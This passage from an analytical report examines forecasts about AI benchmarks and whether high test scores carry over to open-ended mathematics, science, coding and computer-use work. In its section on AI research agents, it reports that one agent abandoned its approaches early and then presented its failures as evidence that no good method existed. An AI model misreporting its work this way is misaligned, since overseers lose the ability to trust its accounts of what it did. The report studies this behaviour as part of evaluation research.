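| January 2026 | Chollet and colleagues: accuracy on the ARC grids is mainly an engineering problem | Scores reach 85% without a scientific breakthrough | 92.5% by July 2026 | Probably right; no date given |
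| January 2026 | Chollet and colleagues: ARC-AGI-3 will stimulate entirely novel ideas | High scores depend on new methods | 62.7% in September 2026; 99.9% with memory features | Doubtful |

### Do the errors lean one way?

Only four rows give an error in months, and three of those forecasts were too slow. That is weak evidence of a general bias. If each error were equally likely to be in either direction, at least three of the four would be in the same direction 62.5% of the time. The three also aren't independent, since all are about AI and mathematics and two come from Tao. If xAI's score with tools counts, the exam forecast was right and all three remaining forecasts were too slow, but three errors would still all be in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

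The predictions that people remember are also biased toward those that seemed wrong. Bloggers and journalists repeatedly quoted Tao's "several years" because o3 seemed to contradict it so quickly. A mathematician who correctly said that the problems would fall within two years would have made a less interesting story in December 2024.

The makers seem to have expected their benchmarks to fall sooner than outside experts did. Phan and colleagues expected rapid progress on their exam, and Naskręcki expected the tier he had helped to write to last no more than three years. Chollet's team had worked on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022 and began a third version before the second came out, so they clearly planned to replace it. Tao and Pak, outside experts who had been asked to comment, gave the longest estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues may be an exception among the makers. They expected their test to become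 more valuable, which implies that they thought it would last some years, and Sevilla's surprise at o3 suggests the same.

Familiarity with models may explain the difference. Phan and colleagues had watched earlier benchmarks fall, and Tier 4's designers had spent a weekend trying to write problems that o4-mini couldn't solve. They also made their forecasts later than Tao, in January and September 2025, so they had seen more evidence.

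### Why were the forecasts wrong?

One explanation is that people took a low launch score to mean that models were far from solving the benchmark. But a model that scores 2% may be just short of solving many of the other problems. A simple forecast from early scores could assume either that the score rises by the same number of points each month or that its log-odds rise by the same amount each month. Under the second assumption, the score rises fastest around 50%.

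FrontierMath's top score went from about 2% in November 2024 to around 20%, o4-mini's score, in April 2025:

- constant points: 18 points in 5 months is 3.6 a month, so the other 30 points take about 8 months
- constant log-odds: a rise from −3.9 to −1.4 in 5 months is 0.5 a month, so reaching 0, which is a score of 50%, takes about 3 months

The same calculation works for Humanity's Last Exam without tools, which went from 8.0% in January 2025 to 25.3% in August:

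| Test | Constant points | Constant log-odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, from April 2025 to 50% | 8 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, from August 2025 to 50% | 10 months | 5.6 months | 9 to 12 months |

On FrontierMath, both methods predicted faster progress than occurred. On the exam, the straight line was about right and the log-odds curve was too fast. Extending the first months of scores would therefore not have led anyone to underestimate the pace. At launch, though, forecasters had a single low score and no rate of progress, so they could easily overestimate how long high scores would take.

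Another explanation is that the forecasters did not account for reasoning models. Tao told Epoch AI that AI systems were bad at learning from a failed approach, and all four interviewees discussed obstacles to progress in research. Epoch AI pointed out that none of them mentioned using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning, which is the method behind o1 and addresses the weakness Tao described.

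The omission was understandable in late 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues had included o1-preview in their launch tests, and like the other models it solved less than 2% of the problems. Phan and colleagues wrote two months later, after OpenAI had announced o3, and theirs was the only forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. That fits the explanation, but Naskręcki knew what reasoning models could do, and his forecast was still at least 15 months too slow.

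Wrong official answers held down scores on Humanity's Last Exam, while FrontierMath scores jumped when Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A forecaster in 2024 who trusted the announced error rate of about one in 20 had no reason to expect either effect to be large. These errors probably explain much of the difference between the two tests, since without them models would have reached 50% on Humanity's Last Exam sooner and progress on FrontierMath would have looked more gradual.

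The designers could also have distorted what they wrote to promote their tests, though promotion explains their slogans better than their errors. "Humanity's Last Exam" is a memorable name that suits the claim to be the final exam of its kind, and Epoch AI had a reason to print Fields medallists' remarks about how hard its problems were. But promotion should lead designers to exaggerate how long a test will last, and the dated forecasts from Phan and colleagues and from Naskręcki don't do that. Chollet had a clear interest in saying that o3 would struggle with his next benchmark, but he was right.

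Vague wording had a larger effect on the grades. "Near term", "enduring", "increasingly valuable" and "fairly short timeline" commit the speaker to very little. The people who used them were describing a new test or answering an interviewer, and probably didn't expect their words to be graded as forecasts. A designer who wants a prediction graded could publish the chance that a model will score above 50% by each of several dates, along with the set of tasks, the harness and whether results with tools count.

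### Was ARC meant to be solved?

Chollet says he never meant his puzzles to last, so he does not consider their fall a failure. In the December 2024 article, he called ARC-AGI "a research tool" for directing attention to unsolved problems. He said that passing it would not prove a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn and do whatever people can. In January 2025, he wrote on the social network Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test he could make of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and that passing it is little indication of how intelligent a system is.

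Critics can reply that Chollet promised more at the beginning. Chollet and colleagues describe the 2019 puzzles as a first concrete attempt to measure general intelligence under his new definition. He gave his modest reading most prominently in the weeks after o3 passed the test. But he says the team had repeated it "dozens of times" during 2024, and the early work on later versions supports him. His position is also reasonable, because a test can detect one missing ability without measuring all the others.

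Almost any outcome fits the reply, because the test can be said to have found a weakness if models fail it, or to have guided research if they pass. Chollet has, however, offered one standard that could count against him. He wrote in December 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

His team has met that challenge twice since then. The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when each was new. Now that GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9% on the games with memory features, the next attempt will be more informative. A new benchmark that people find easy and models fail would show that the gap is still there. If the team can't make one, the gap may have closed, or these designers may just have run out of ideas. Other groups would have to try before anyone could tell which.

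## Do high scores on these tests carry over to open-ended work?

High scores carry over only partly to open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but settled 2 of 68 open mathematical conjectures. Software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes from 2024 and 2025 that passed SWE-bench's tests. Some scores on longer, less constrained work are also rising fast, but mostly on tests that a computer grades. Experts have judged such work only from models that developers have since replaced.

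### Conjectures that nobody had settled

Every problem in FrontierMath's four tiers has an answer that its author knows. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead tested five models on 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved. Most come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, whose problems Bloom collects on a website. Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting of the 652 still open there, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

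The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They could try to prove or disprove each conjecture. Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none, although Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that attempt cost $405. The harness had underestimated the cost because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score.

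The third conjecture dates from 1931 and was probably the longest-standing of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

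Larger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five of the 68 conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled, compared with about $10,000 in the main test.

The drop from 97.6% to 3% partly reflects how Bloom chose the conjectures. AI systems had already solved several problems on his website, including three famous ones, and he selected from what was left. This works like adversarial filtering and helps explain why the older models scored zero. Lean also adds work, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write it in a form that Lean accepts.

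### Other evidence from research mathematics

FrontierMath Open Problems, another collection from Epoch AI, has 50 unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. In March 2026, mathematicians confirmed a solution found with GPT-5.4 Pro to one of them, a Ramsey-type problem about how large a structure can get before a certain pattern has to appear in it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 38% on the original Tier 4 that month, so a model can help with an open problem without having mastered the closed ones.

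The share of these problems that models solve is hard to interpret. The collection's makers estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. In July, the makers also withdrew two problems because the programs that check the answers might have missed correct ones.

The most striking results of 2026 came from outside benchmarks. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. On 1 August, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science. Such announcements prove that a model can contribute to an important discovery, but people rarely publish their failed attempts, their costs or how much they guided the model. Fable 5 can therefore be credited with the Jacobian counterexample and still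 score zero on the 68 conjectures.

A project called First Proof falls between the two kinds of problem. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved in their own research but never published. In the project's second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That figure combines all four systems, so a single system may have done worse. Still, the result suggests that models can handle many of the smaller problems that come up in research, and that Bloom's conjectures are difficult even by research standards.

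### Science questions and research projects

OpenAI published FrontierScience, a two-part benchmark, in December 2025. Medallists from international science olympiads wrote 100 short-answer questions for the olympiad part, and doctoral students and more senior scientists wrote 60 longer tasks for the research part. One research task is to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound changes its electronic structure and reactivity, and how chemists can make such alterations.

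GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part. The standard error of that 52-point gap is about 7 points, so it isn't due to chance. Grading could explain some of it, because another model, GPT-5, marks each research answer out of ten and counts it as correct only if it gets at least seven. An answer worth six points therefore counts the same as one worth zero. OpenAI also discarded some tasks that its own models had solved, which probably lowered both scores.

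Even the research tasks are fairly closed, since a scientist has already chosen the question and written the marking scheme. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the marking scheme in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike the data it started with.

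Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own computation, additional credit to run experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented machines that they had to repair themselves. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors at this stage. The agents were weak at judging which ideas deserved more work. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then presented its failures as evidence that no good method existed. AI reviewers identified many of the faults the experts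 later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same faults. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them less open to a different one. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. These weaknesses could have lowered the scores by a point or two, but a paper that scored 1 would probably have been rejected without them too.

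AI research also includes tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, and agents have beaten human experts at some of them. The contrast with open-ended work suggests that choosing what to try is harder for agents than improving a metric someone else chose.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench counts a repair as correct if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer must also accept it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed code changes.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or a model wrote each one.

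They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had in fact accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, to allow for reviewers' inconsistency:

adjusted rate = approval rate / 0.68

A model with approved patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks but wrote acceptable patches for only about 23%, so the maintainers approved about 40% of the patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

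Some of the rejected patches had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the bug. OpenAI found the opposite fault in many SWE-bench tasks, whose tests are so strict that they reject good repairs. But when METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks.

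This is the cleanest comparison available because the same patches were judged by both standards, so task difficulty can't explain the gap. The models may still be able to write acceptable code, since they had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, which grades a patch on code quality as well as hidden tests. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic's June 2026 results on the hardest subset were 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. The same models scored between 58.6% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Part of the difference is probably due to harder tasks rather than the quality checks.

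### Computer tasks that take hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 jobs that involve email, banking, office software and other programs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one job, the agent has to claim back travel expenses by reading the employer's rules, finding the amounts on receipts and matching them with bank charges. Partway through, an email arrives that changes the claim, and the agent should ask the user when the documents disagree.

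Each OSWorld 2.0 job has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports full completion, which requires passing every checkpoint, while other rankings use a partial score that gives credit for each one passed. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld.

The agents usually operated the programs well, but they forgot requirements, missed new information and skipped the final check. These problems were worse on longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the jobs that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes.

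Scores have risen since then. This table takes the later results from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a leaderboard that collects scores from several testers, as of late November 2026:

| Model | Tester | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
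| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark but doesn't develop the models it tested, so its 31.4% is safer to rely on than Anthropic's 41.7%. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra's 72.6% simply as its score, which readers could easily mistake for the share of jobs completed. The leaderboard has no results for Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

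### Do scores run ahead, or does other work lag behind?

These gaps may exist because developers train models on closed questions with checkable answers, so scores on such questions improve faster than the models' usefulness. METR's results fit this explanation well, since a program can reward a model for passing tests but can't easily judge whether a maintainer would want to keep the code. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe also fit, since no automatic check can detect when an agent has given up on a good idea too early.

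The Erdős conjectures fit this pattern less well. A computer can check a Lean proof perfectly, so developers can reward correct proofs in training. Yet the best model solved only 3% of the conjectures, probably because the mathematics is difficult.

The other reading is that performance on open-ended work is rising too, but later. Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose by about 11 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on the hardest part of FrontierCode, and only the newest of the five models solved any Erdős conjectures. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work at the command line. The Agents' Last Exam result is a partial-credit score, as IBTimes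 UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how many more assignments the model finished.

Small errors add up over many steps, which can produce such a lag. If an agent's errors were independent, raising its pass rate at each of 27 checkpoints from 95% to 99% would raise the share of jobs it completed from about 25% (0.95²⁷) to 76% (0.99²⁷). Scores on long jobs would then stay low until models became very reliable, and rise quickly after that. Real errors aren't independent, though. Opus 4.8 passed only about half of the checkpoints but still completed a fifth of the jobs, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain jobs.

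Most of the rising scores can't decide between the two readings, because they also come from tests with mostly automatic marking. Developers can train for long computer tasks with checkpoints just as they can for short questions. The more informative cases are those in which experts judge the result, and there the evidence is old:

| Work | Confined test | Less confined work | Who judged the less confined work | Age of the evidence |
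|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on Tier 4 | 3% of the Erdős conjectures | A computer | Recent: GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026 |
| Science | GPT-5.2: 77% on olympiad questions | 25% on research tasks | An AI model | Old: December 2025 |
| AI research | Agents beat experts on some fixed targets | Claude Opus 4.8: two rejections | The original authors | Old: Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026 |
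| Code review | Five models: just under 60% pass the tests | About 33% after adjustment | Maintainers | Old: models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.5% on short tasks | 20.6% of long jobs | Mostly a computer | Old, but newer models reach 31–42% |

The paired figures suggest that test scores exceed performance on open-ended work in every field, though the size of the gap depends on how hard the open-ended work is. They also suggest that results on long tasks lag behind test scores when a computer can grade the work. For work that experts have to judge, the only trend comes from METR, which found that maintainers' approval of five models' work rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the models' test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap was widening, because the estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and falls to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when the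 sample includes only models that set records.

Maintainers could settle much of this by reviewing patches from late-2026 models. If they approved clearly more than 40% of the patches that pass the tests, code quality would be catching up with test scores. If they still approved 40%, even though test scores had risen from under 60% to 95%, the models would mainly have become better at passing tests.
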